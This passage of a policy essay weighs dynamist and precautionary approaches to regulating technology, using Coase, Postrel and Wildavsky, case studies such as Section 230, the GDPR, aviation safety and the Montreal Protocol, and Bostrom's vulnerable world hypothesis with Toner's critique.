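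Her alternative comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who pointed out in 1960 that preventing such a harm to one group harms another. Closing a steel mill spares people its smoke but hurts those who make and buy steel. In *When It Comes to Enforcing Taste, It's Best to Tread Lightly* (The New York Times, 2000), Postrel works through Coase's numbers. A factory's smoke does $100 of damage, and a $90 device would stop it. A $100 tax would persuade the owner to install the device. But if the neighbours could avoid the smoke for $40, by moving or buying their own equipment, the device wastes $50. If bargaining cost nothing, the parties would find the cheaper solution whoever held the legal right. In reality, gathering everyone affected and negotiating is expensive, so it matters who the law gives the right to.

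Postrel concludes that people should usually put up with an ugly garage, because they can easily look away. But she accepts regulating gross air pollution from sources such as the steel mills of around 1969, because people could hardly avoid inhaling it and a mill could fairly easily fit scrubbers or burn cleaner coal. She writes that the burden of proof for regulation "is not infinite, but it is high".

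This is hard to reconcile with her chapter, where she says that even officials who sincerely try to balance costs and benefits lack the information to do so. Yet someone has to compare the $90 with the $40. The two positions are consistent only if officials may act when the gap is so wide that they don't need precise figures. That standard is sensible, and the smoke of 1969 probably met it, but it gives little help when the costs and benefits are close.

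She also adds to Coase's sum the value of what people might learn from experiments that a rule would block. She is right that regulators tend to forget this value. But nobody can measure the value of a discovery that hasn't happened, so an opponent could use it to defeat almost any regulation, much as Frank can use spillovers to justify one.

Weighing costs also requires some view of what belongs to whom. In a 1999 review of Postrel, Edward Younkins noted that her vision rests on a libertarian framework in which each person is free as long as he doesn't violate the equivalent rights of others. In a pollution dispute, the parties often disagree about what those rights are. In *Libertarianism, Law and Economics*, Zywicki (2013) imagines a Mr Burns who enjoys looking at a stretch of water that a factory uses to make vaccines for children. A judge told only to respect property could not decide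 which of them has the right to the water or, if Burns has it, whether to stop the factory or make it pay him.

### When payment comes too late

Tort law usually acts after the damage, by making the person responsible pay. This works for a dented car, but the dead cannot collect compensation, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. *Property and Half-Torts* (Fennell, 2007) describes the familiar idea in tort theory that a wrong has two separable parts, the risky activity and the harmful outcome. A drunk driver who gets home safely has created the risk without the harm. The law can forbid drunk driving or wait for a crash, but waiting does very little for the victim when no payment could make up for the harm.

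Epstein allows injunctions against threatened harm. Postrel's criteria include no such provision, although her ban on sheltered experiments could supply one. A firm worth ten million dollars whose experiment could do a billion dollars of damage to others is sheltered from 99 percent of the possible loss, because it can lose no more than it is worth. If her ban covers such cases, a dynamist could support compulsory insurance or a limit imposed before any harm occurs. Postrel doesn't draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow from her words, and it would matter for any technology that could do damage on that scale, including AI.

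Postrel's own examples of risk mostly concern people who choose to bear it themselves. In a talk on the book at the Independent Institute, she said that sleeping in contact lenses raised the risk of a corneal ulcer 8 to 12 times, and that she was suffering from her third. She still wanted the lenses on the market, because safer ones would be developed only if doctors and patients were willing to use the less safe ones. Her argument is persuasive when the person deciding is the one at risk. Safety rules can also cause harm. Postrel observes that technocrats required air bags for everyone because they were a good idea for some people, and the bags turned out to injure children and small adults.

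### Who guards the framework, and what if the criteria clash?

Competition keeps a university's rules in check, but people cannot easily leave the legal framework that governs all universities. Some Russian firms in the 1990s partly escaped theirs by writing contracts payable in natural gas for delivery in Germany, so that German courts would enforce them. Postrel admits that such arrangements are expensive. Most people have to rely on the courts and police they have.

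She wants those police to stop anyone who silences critics by force. She credits the British authorities with enforcing the law against the Luddites, who broke machines, and with protecting the novelist Salman Rushdie from religious vigilantes. In the segregated South, by contrast, the authorities did not control violence against people who broke racial norms, and that violence helped keep things as they were. But she also thinks that government, which protects the framework, is the most able to wreck it because it has the greatest power to block criticism. It can ban an idea and imprison people for expressing it.

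As a safeguard, Postrel would keep the outermost rules very general and hard to change. She borrows a comparison from the writer Stewart Brand, likening these rules to a building's foundations, which stay put while the owners replace the plumbing and move the furniture. In the same way, a stable framework can make room for rapid change. But if the outermost rules are bad, they will be just as hard to change. Postrel says much less about who should write these rules or how people should replace them, which gives some support to James Ceaser's complaint about her unexplained "architects".

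The criteria can also conflict. If an employee has promised not to work for a competitor, enforcing that clause honours a commitment, while refusing to enforce it protects competition and lets her use what she knows. Marriage is a harder case, and Postrel and Epstein disagree about it. Postrel complains that no-fault divorce laws nullify marriage contracts that require both partners' consent to end them. Epstein would give either partner the right to leave, on payment of alimony and support. Both believe in contracts, but Postrel gives more weight to the promise and Epstein to the freedom to leave. Postrel's criteria are not ranked, so they don't settle the disagreement.

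### A smoke limit, criterion by criterion

Some rules clearly fail the criteria. In the late 1990s, Portland, Oregon, required windows and doors to fill at least 15 percent of a new house's front and limited the garage to half of it. These requirements replaced the owner's knowledge of what he needs with one detailed pattern, and they made a two-car garage impossible on many lots. A limit on smoke in a steel town in 1969, the kind of regulation Postrel accepts, is harder to judge.

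A legislature could order every mill to install the same scrubber, or it could cap the soot from each chimney and leave the method to the owner. The cap leaves people freer to act on their own knowledge, because one mill may find cleaner coal cheaper while another prefers the scrubber. Somebody still has to set the cap, and a cap of zero would close the mills while a very high one would change nothing. The owners know roughly what each reduction would cost them, and the townspeople know how much they mind the soot, but no official knows both.

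To be generic, the cap should apply to every chimney, whoever owns it and whatever it serves. But then a mill could build ten chimneys and divide its smoke among them. A cap on each firm would prevent this, but it would give a huge mill and a small bakery the same limit. The drafters also have to decide whether the cap covers household fires.

A furnace lasts for decades, so its owner needs to know that the cap will hold. If doctors then discover that soot is far more harmful than anyone had thought, the legislature has to choose between keeping its commitment to the owner and acting on the new evidence. It can soften this conflict by setting review dates in advance, though an owner would still have to build without knowing what the later caps will be.

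The cap improves feedback because a mill that once left its neighbours to bear the burden of its smoke now has to bear some of it. But the owners of established mills may lobby to exempt old furnaces, so that the cap would restrict only new competitors. The competition criterion counts against this exemption, though the commitments criterion counts somewhat in its favour because the owners built those furnaces under the earlier law.

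Rules can also be nested. A town could adopt a stricter cap than the state's, or a looser one if its people preferred higher wages to cleaner air, and anyone who disliked the choice could move. But this works only while the smoke stays in town. If it drifts into the next valley, the people there become part of an experiment they never agreed to join. The general cap therefore has to cover at least the area the smoke reaches, and someone must decide how thin the smoke has to be before it no longer counts.

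## Does the historical record favour dynamist governance of technology?

Governments have regulated so many new technologies that both dynamists and technocrats can find support in the record by picking cases that turned out well under the rules they prefer. Dynamists can cite the American internet of the 1990s, which grew fast under light rules, while technocrats can cite airliners, which regulators must approve before they carry paying passengers and which now rarely crash.

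Two further cases, the EU's privacy law and the treaty that protects the ozone layer, mix the categories more. All four cases are famous, three of them because they went well, so they can't show how often light or heavy regulation succeeds. Measuring that would require listing technologies, including forgotten ones, before looking at the results. The four cases can still refute a sweeping claim, such as that prior approval always stops improvement. They can also suggest which features of a law produced a result, as long as one takes rival explanations seriously.

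### The American internet of the 1990s

In July 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a policy paper consistent with Postrel's chapter on rules. It proposed that private companies should lead the development of online trade and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on it. Where law was necessary, the paper called for it to be predictable, minimal, consistent and simple. Ira Magaziner, who led the work, had helped to design Clinton's vast and unsuccessful health-care plan four years earlier, so he was one of the chastened technocrats whom Postrel welcomed as allies.

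By then Congress had passed the law that mattered most to online services, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. In 1995 a New York court had held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable as the publisher of an anonymous user's message accusing the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, because Prodigy screened its users' posts. Another court had earlier found a rival service that screened nothing not liable, so a company that tried to keep its boards civil ran the greater legal risk. Section 230 reversed this. It provides that an online service is not to be treated as the publisher of what its users write, and it protects services that remove material in good faith.

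According to the Census Bureau, about 18 percent of American households had internet access in 1997 and about half had it by 2001. Many of the new online businesses depended on listings and reviews that no editor had read. In *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article in a Harvard law journal, Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska quotes a federal trade commissioner who credited the internet's benefits to entrepreneurs' "freedom to experiment".

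Most of this policy was dynamist, because each site could write its own rules and users who disliked them could leave for another site. The stasist part of the same 1996 Act was a ban on sending indecent material to minors online, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1997.

Section 230 itself does badly on Postrel's criterion about feedback, because it protects online services from liability for some of their own mistakes. In 1995 somebody posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and asked the company to take the posts down. When he sued over its slow response, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the company even though he had told it about the posts.

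The American internet also had advantages other than light rules. The US government had paid for the early network, and a European public laboratory had given away the software of the World Wide Web. Federal regulators had exempted data services from the per-minute charges that long-distance telephone companies paid, which helped keep dial-up access cheap. American start-ups had plenty of venture capital and a huge domestic market. In 2000 the EU gave hosting companies a weaker form of liability protection, and Europe did not produce a company comparable to Google. The case is good evidence that light rules can accompany very rapid experimentation, but it doesn't establish how much of the growth they caused.

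### A privacy law and the apps that never appeared

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It applies to any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based. It gives users the right to see, correct, delete and move their data, and restricts what companies may do with data without consent. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

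Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied GDPR's effect on innovation in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, following 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Google publishes no catalogue, so they built a list by following the store's suggestions of similar apps and checked every app on it each quarter. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before the law took effect, and 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter of 2018. By the end of that year, the store had shrunk by almost a third.

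They also found that the entry of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. This was harder to measure because their method often discovered an app some months after its launch, so recent launches would have looked scarce even without a new law. They therefore compared groups of apps at the same age, for example by counting only those discovered within two quarters of launch.

Their most interesting result is that usage of new apps, relative to the number of Android users, fell by 45.3 percent, almost as much as the number of new apps. If developers had been able to tell in advance which apps would succeed, a law that raised costs would have deterred mainly apps few people would use, and usage would have fallen much less than the number of new apps. The result fits Postrel's case against planners, since even the developers seem to have had little idea which apps people would want.

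It is hard to tell whether the GDPR caused any of this, because the law reached so far that no part of the world could serve as a comparison. In the following year, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared, while the figures for six distant countries, including Japan and India, ranged from 37.7 to 50 percent. Janßen and colleagues take this similarity as a sign of the law's global reach, but the figures would look the same if something else had removed the apps everywhere.

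Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, think Google caused the fall in the number of apps in its store. The number began to drop in late March 2018, well before the GDPR took effect, and more than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day. Apple's store showed no similar collapse. Google had announced new technical requirements in December 2017 and was getting better at detecting clones and apps that took sensitive data without a privacy policy. Removing such apps would also explain why those that asked for sensitive permissions disappeared at almost twice the rate of others, which Janßen and colleagues had counted as evidence against the law.

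The purge of clones is the more plausible part of this explanation, because Google's announcement applied the technical requirements only to new apps and updates, starting in August 2018. Only Google knows why each app disappeared, and Kollnig and Binns end by asking platforms to publish such data.

The dispute over exits may not matter much. In Technology Policy Institute's *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation*, one of the study's four authors said that the apps that disappeared were no great loss because they had few users, and that the fall in entry was the important effect. The fall in entry is also better supported, since the number of new apps fell by half in Apple's store too. But on both platforms the fall began in 2017. Janßen and colleagues attribute this early decline to developers anticipating the law, though Apple had also begun to reject apps made from commercial templates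 that year. The best direct evidence is their survey of 650 German developers, in which one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one.

The study's estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps deserves less weight. It comes from a simulation that deletes 47.2 percent of apps at random. If developers can predict success even slightly, the loss falls to 17.5 percent, and if apps are much closer substitutes for one another than the study assumes, it falls to about 13 percent.

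The gains in privacy seem to have been modest. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50 to 44 percent, partly continuing an earlier trend. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig et al., 2021) compared about a million apps from 2017 with another million from 2020 and found that the median number of tracking companies' addresses in an app's code had risen from 9 to 11. *Innovation and the GDPR* (Martin and von Grafenstein, 2026) reviewed the wider economic research and found serious flaws in some of the best-known papers, but concluded that the law has, on balance, significantly reduced innovation in Europe.

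The GDPR has several dynamist features, so this is not simply a defeat for stasis. It applies the same principles to a hospital and a game, leaves many choices to the individual user, and gives users a right to move their data, which should help competitors. Its stasist part is the compliance work it requires for every app before anyone has complained, such as getting legal advice and updating policies. Much of that cost is the same for an app with fifty users as for one with fifty million, so a general rule can still discourage the small, cheap experiments that Postrel values most. Mississippi's requirement that social networks verify their users' ages had the same effect. Dickinson notes that Bluesky, a small network, stopped operating there and that Mastodon, another small rival, said it lacked the means to comply.

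### Airliners and confidential reports

Commercial aviation relies largely on the kind of central permission Postrel opposes. A manufacturer must show that a new design meets detailed standards before the aircraft enters service, and airlines, pilots and mechanics all need certificates. Yet the worldwide risk of death on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to a 2024 analysis by Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra.

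Certification is only part of the aviation safety system. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

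The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a scheme to collect reports of such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA has received the reports, removed the names and circulated the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and can publicly criticize the FAA. These arrangements support criticism and feedback, as Postrel wants rules to do. They also let airlines learn from one another's mistakes before anyone dies, which customer choice alone would not do.

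Airline regulation was also something close to an experiment with technocracy. For forty years the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which American airlines could fly between which cities and what they could charge. In 1978 Congress began to abolish these controls but kept the safety rules. New airlines entered, fares fell and flying continued to get safer. A government can evidently regulate strictly how aircraft are built and still leave routes and prices to competition.

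Nobody can say exactly how much certification improved safety, because other things changed too. Jet engines were more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, and radar and flight simulators improved. Airlines also had strong reasons to avoid crashes, since passengers notice them and the crew are on board. Prior approval also has drawbacks. Certifying a new engine for small private planes is so expensive that many still fly with designs from the 1950s and burn leaded fuel. The FAA partly recognized the problem in 2016, when it replaced many detailed design rules for small planes with performance standards.

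Regulation and competition both failed to keep the Boeing 737 MAX safe. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, because software that relied on a single sensor pushed the nose down. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let it keep flying. Competition made things worse, since Boeing was racing Airbus and had promised airlines that their pilots would need no new simulator training.

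### A ban that left the substitutes open

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and for cleaning circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays before their government banned most of them in 1978. But other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production had returned to about its earlier peak.

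The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by 1998. Members later agreed to a complete phase-out by 1996, with a longer schedule and financial help for poorer countries. They also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside the treaty. Production of the chemicals the treaty covers has fallen by about 99 percent. In 2022 the United Nations' scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over the Antarctic.

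Having a central authority abolish a whole industry's product by a fixed date resembles the technocratic kind of stasis Postrel describes, but the treaty did not choose the replacements. Some electronics firms switched to solvents made from citrus fruit, some used water, and others changed their soldering so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. The limits were also fairly general. They applied to a country's total for a group of chemicals, each weighted by the damage it does to ozone. CFC-113 counts as 0.8 of CFC-11, so a country could give up one tonne of CFC-11 and make 1.25 tonnes of CFC-113 instead.

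The treaty also addressed the conflict between keeping a commitment to investors and acting on new evidence, which the soot cap had left unresolved. Governments must review the science at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority that includes both rich and poor countries can tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list without a new treaty. A refrigerator maker in 1988 knew that the rules were getting stricter, though not what the final date would be.

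The ban also seems to have caused some of the experiments. Du Pont, the largest producer, gave up its search for substitutes around 1981, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. This suggests that a prohibition can lead people to try new things as well as restrict what they may try.

Other bans may not go as well. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest could hope to profit from selling the replacements. Usable substitutes existed for most purposes, though some had problems. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to cut those too. American asthma patients had to pay more when new patented inhalers replaced cheap ones that used CFCs. Still, it is hard to think of another reason the world would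 have stopped making such a useful chemical so quickly, so the case for cause and effect is stronger here than for the internet, the GDPR or aviation.

### Should lawmakers wait?

Some writers on AI law conclude more simply from history that legislators should hold back until they understand a technology. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, think policymakers err far more often by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Early laws build in assumptions about how a technology works, and they are hard to repeal because companies and officials adapt to them. They can also spread beyond the state that passed them, as when California's rule on flammable furniture became in effect a national standard and brought flame retardants that may be toxic into homes across the country.

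Dickinson and Frazier would rely first on the common law, which judges develop case by case. If a chatbot defames someone or a driverless car hits a pedestrian, courts already know how to assess fault, and lawsuits reveal facts that legislators could not have foreseen. Where a statute is unavoidable, they want it to take effect only once officials can enforce it, to require a later check on whether it worked, and to expire unless legislators renew it.

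Dickinson's own article gives a detailed example of a law that aged badly. In 1986 Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to punish people who broke into government and financial computers. Amendments extended it to practically any machine on the internet, and the Act also covered anyone who "exceeds authorized access". Once office workers had computers, prosecutors and employers could argue that someone who broke a workplace policy had broken federal law. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in the case of a policeman who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons.

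The example gives Dickinson only limited support. The trouble came from broad wording that judges had to interpret, and lower courts disagreed about it for many years. He recommends much the same process. The internet of the 1990s is an even harder case for him, because there the common law threatened the experiments. The Prodigy ruling applied ordinary defamation principles to a new technology, and Congress protected online services with an early statute written specifically for them.

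Dickinson also writes that the history of technology is not "a record of disasters narrowly averted by preemptive legislation". His examples include the printing press, novels, comic books and video games, all of which frightened people and turned out to be tolerable. A list that started with CFCs and thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects and that an American regulator refused to approve, would make a stronger case for regulation. Dickinson has a good reply about drugs. The public blames regulators for approving a harmful medicine but rarely notices the patients who died waiting for a good one, which is a reason to distrust both lists.

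The strongest objection to waiting comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the harm is obvious, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol, which was hard to remove once refineries and engines depended on it.

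In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that a decision not to act also shapes society. They accept that early rules often target the wrong problem. When steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected exploding boilers. But they argue that governments can pass a rule, learn from it and change it, so they don't have to choose between acting blindly and acting too late.

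Collingridge's own answer was that societies should prefer decisions whose mistakes are quick to detect and easy to correct, which is very close to what Postrel means by putting learning first. He thought planners were as ignorant of the future as everyone else, so he did not side with them.

Dickinson and Frazier fear that laws will become hard to change, and Collingridge feared the same of technologies, so the two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Section 230 is an example of both problems, since it has survived largely intact for thirty years, partly because some of the richest companies in the world now depend on it. But governments can change a law quickly when they want to. The European Commission announced plans to revise its AI Act before the Act was fully in force, and The National Law Review reported that the changes took effect in July 2026. However, The Regulatory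 Review cites pressure from the Trump administration as a reason for the announcement, so the revision is a poor example of officials learning from evidence.

Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American politicians will write laws that expire or adapt, because voters reward visible action and punish what looks like backtracking. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser also admit that rules tend to persist even when evidence turns against them. The Montreal Protocol is some evidence against this pessimism, since its members tightened the schedule within three years of signing it. But the new evidence in that case favoured a stricter rule, and the biggest producer had stopped resisting. It is harder for a government to act on new evidence when that means loosening a rule that has defenders, or imposing one on an industry that has grown rich without it.

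## When does learning by trial and error fail?

Doughnut shop owners mostly make the kind of mistake Collingridge preferred. The owner of a failing shop starts losing money within weeks, has a fair idea why, and can change the recipe.

Trial and error works when people survive their errors, notice them, trace them to a cause and correct them before the next trial. Many technologies have failed one of these conditions without threatening civilization. Asbestos workers often fell ill decades after they breathed the dust, so builders went on installing asbestos long after it had begun to kill people.

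Nobody could overlook the failures of the De Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. The Comet entered service in 1952, and three broke up in the air in 1953 and 1954. Investigators blamed the first crash on a storm. After the second, the airline grounded its Comets, and engineers made dozens of changes to guard against fire and other possible causes. The planes went back into service, and sixteen days later another broke up. Engineers found the cause only after that crash, when tests in a water tank showed that repeated pressurization was cracking the cabin.

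In *Which Future?*, an essay on dangerous technologies, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) argues that companies supply safety well when failure quickly and visibly harms their customers, and badly when the harm comes late or falls on somebody else. He at first blamed the Comet's crashes on its square windows, until a reader told him that this was a myth based on a misreading of the accident report. The correction doesn't affect his general argument.

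The Comet crashes killed passengers, but the aviation industry survived and built stronger cabins. The usual case for trial and error depends on the people who suffer a failure being only part of a larger group that can learn from it.

### Resilience and anticipation

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, built a theory of safety around that difference in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted two strategies, anticipation and resilience. In anticipation, a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them before they do damage, for example by banning certain drugs. Resilience is the ability to cope with dangers once they have appeared, and his example is an industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases. Postrel used the contrast in *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (Forbes ASAP, 1997), an article about Silicon Valley that called anticipation a kind of static planning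 that assumes perfect foresight.

Wildavsky mostly favoured resilience. He opposed the demand for "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything until someone has shown it will do no harm. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* written four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began, Wildavsky (1979) answered people who might think the accident had refuted him. He wrote that if you can't do anything without knowing how it will turn out, you can't do anything new. The steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people found faults in the early ones.

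He also thought that the same things often contain both danger and safety, so removing one risk can increase another. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of the book, gives examples. When a government bans cyclamates, which are artificial sweeteners, people eat more saccharin. When it blocks nuclear power, people burn more coal and wood. When needless precautions make flying more expensive, more people drive.

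Wildavsky also argued, more harshly, that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and some of them fail. He called this the rule of sacrifice. The sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, replied that people whose lives are damaged by someone else's experiment will get little comfort from a vague benefit to society as a whole. The rule also works only if the parts fail separately. For example, a spare engine is not much use if one fire can destroy both engines. Short cites Charles Perrow's work on "normal accidents", in which the parts of a system are so tightly connected that failures spread in ways nobody calculated.

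Wildavsky allowed for anticipation. According to Short, he preferred it when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. When only one of these is true, he still wanted more resilience and less anticipation, because the preventive measure may do more harm than good. The American swine flu campaign of 1976 fits his warning. Doctors had a vaccine but could not predict whether an epidemic would come. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and stopped the programme after some of them developed a paralysing disorder.

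These two conditions leave out whether a society could recover. Under Wildavsky's test, society should rely on resilience, the capacity to bounce back, even when a disaster is both unpredictable and impossible to recover from. He had come closer to an answer ten years earlier in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), where he and Sanford Weiner wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". In his 1979 letter he likewise accepted precautions against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and left the rest to resilience.

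But in the same letter Wildavsky distrusted people who finish a risk assessment and then add that it would be prudent to be conservative. He argued that a proper assessment already accounts for how awful each outcome would be, so the extra caution only adds the assessor's own preferences. His argument works if the assessment includes everything that people would lose. An assessment that includes the deaths from a final disaster but omits all the later discoveries and corrections the disaster would prevent is too optimistic, and adding those losses doesn't count anything twice.

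He was also willing to limit a technology for the sake of resilience. He did not want nuclear power banned, but he said he would want to limit it if it were about to dominate the energy industry, because a country with many energy sources can respond when one fails. A dynamist could accept this reasoning quite easily, since the limit would preserve the alternatives people need for comparison.

### A hundred trials

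Suppose a society tries a hundred new things, one after another, and each has a 1% chance of causing ruin, after which there are no more trials. If the society learns nothing that lowers this risk, its probability of surviving all hundred is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Now suppose that the society learns enough from each trial it survives to halve the risk of the next. The risks are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to less than 2% however many trials there are. The chance of surviving them all therefore stays near 98%. About half of the total risk comes from the first trial, before the society has learned anything.

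| What happens to the 1% risk | Chance of surviving 100 trials |
|---|---|
| It never changes | 37% |
| It halves after every 20 trials | 68% |
| It falls by a tenth after each trial | 90% |
| It halves after each trial | 98% |

A constant risk represents lessons that do not carry over, either because each new technology is too unlike the last or because a trial that came close to ruin looks like one that was never dangerous. The halving represents noticing a problem, finding its cause and fixing it in time. Few industries have improved that fast, so the assumption is generous, but the 90% in the table suggests that much slower learning still helps a great deal. Survival is lower when the risk halves only after every twenty trials. This could happen if people learn just as much from their experience as before but have already started nineteen more trials by the time they understand it.

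The sum works only if "ruin" means something final. Thalidomide and the Comet crashes were terrible, but people survived to study them, so in this model they count as lessons. The model also treats a society that tries nothing as perfectly safe. Wildavsky would rightly object that diseases and famines kill people whether or not anybody invents anything, and that some of the forgone trials would have reduced those dangers.

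The calculation does, however, weaken one of his arguments. Wildavsky reasoned that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers, since society keeps getting safer despite a constant supply of new hazards. Short thought this went too far, partly because governments had contributed to the improvement by monitoring public health. The record is also weak evidence about the risk of ruin, because a ruined society would leave no one to study it. Of a hundred societies that faced a constant 1% risk, about 37 would finish with no disaster, and their historians might conclude that the trials had been safe. Long experience is better evidence about accidents that happen often.

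### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether some future invention might be impossible to survive under present institutions. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck more than care, and it cannot return a ball to the urn.

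Bostrom's main example is an imagined nuclear bomb that needs only some glass, a metal object and an electric current. Real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but physicists in the early 1930s could not have known that. The difficulty of getting the material seems to have mattered a good deal. Nielsen notes that after the weapons designer Ted Taylor hinted in a 1974 book that a bomb could be very simple, at least two people worked out plausible designs for home-made ones, but they had no way of getting the uranium or plutonium.

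Bostrom hypothesizes that, if technology continues to develop, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate on global problems. People's motives also vary widely. Many act mainly in their own interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

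He distinguishes four ways in which this could end badly, with rather technical labels.

| Type | How the devastation happens | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small group can cause it, and some group wants to | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make at home |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by using destructive weapons first | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
| 2b | Very many people gain from small harms that add up | A climate far more sensitive to emissions than ours |
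| 0 | The inventors cause it by accident | A nuclear test that ignites the atmosphere |

Bostrom thinks that handling Type 1 would require police who could stop almost anyone in time. He imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while software watches for suspicious acts and alerts an officer. He thinks Type 2 would require a global authority that could overrule states. He also considers restricting research and changing people's motives, but doubts that either could do enough. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and acknowledges that a tyrant could abuse the powers he describes.

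Bostrom's threshold for devastation is lower than the ruin in the hundred trials. It covers anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The Black Death killed a much larger share of Europeans than that, and Europe recovered. Some of his black balls would therefore leave survivors who could learn from the disaster. This means his hypothesis could be true even if trial and error never ended, though the chance to learn is hardly a reason to accept such a disaster.

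### Toner's reply

Helen Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, calls Bostrom's article probably her least favourite paper on existential risk. She quotes his conclusion that a general ability to handle black balls would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some cases would have to be in place before the dangerous technology exists, and says it is hard to get more stasist than that. She isn't sure whether he meant it as a recommendation or as philosophical exploration. But she thinks the paper has been influential, and that many people concerned with AI safety share its assumption that only top-down control can deal with a sufficiently dangerous technology.

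When Toner criticizes Bostrom's paper, people often ask whether she denies that black balls exist or knows another way to deal with them. The first part of her three-part answer is that if black balls are real, we are probably doomed. This is more a forecast than an objection, because if Bostrom's system would work, we would not be doomed, and the existence of black balls would be a reason to build it. Toner may mean that nobody would build such a system in time, or that it would fail, which is quite plausible, but she doesn't argue for it.

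Her next point is that many people fixate on solutions to black balls and seem not to care how bad those solutions would be in a world without any. The complaint is fair, because everybody would have to live under the remedy from the start. If the urn holds no black balls, people would have given up their privacy and much of their freedom for nothing. A worldwide surveillance system could also itself become the disaster. This weakens a reply Bostrom could make, that people pay for fire insurance even if their house never burns down, because insurance doesn't give the insurer power over the house. If surveillance removed a 1% risk of ruin from each trial but introduced a 1% risk of permanent tyranny over the same period, a society that counts both outcomes as final would have gained nothing.

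Toner's last and most useful point is that there may be a few pure black balls, but there are probably also many dark grey ones whose danger depends on the society around them, and it would be a mistake to treat all of those as black. Bostrom's definition allows for this, because most of his black balls are black only under the semi-anarchic default condition. Toner and Bostrom differ over how much that condition has to change. Nielsen is more worried about such discoveries than Toner, but also thinks the question should be how vulnerable the world is, and that the answer changes with its institutions.

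Nielsen uses fire as an example of how societies can make themselves less vulnerable to the misuse of something dangerous without trying to control every user. Anybody can buy matches. Societies have made the surroundings safer rather than the matches, through building materials, alarms, fire codes and fire brigades. He cites an estimate that the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014. Some of these measures are compulsory and quite detailed, so the approach isn't purely dynamist, but they don't require monitoring everyone who has a match. They also took a long time to develop, and many cities burned before they were in place.

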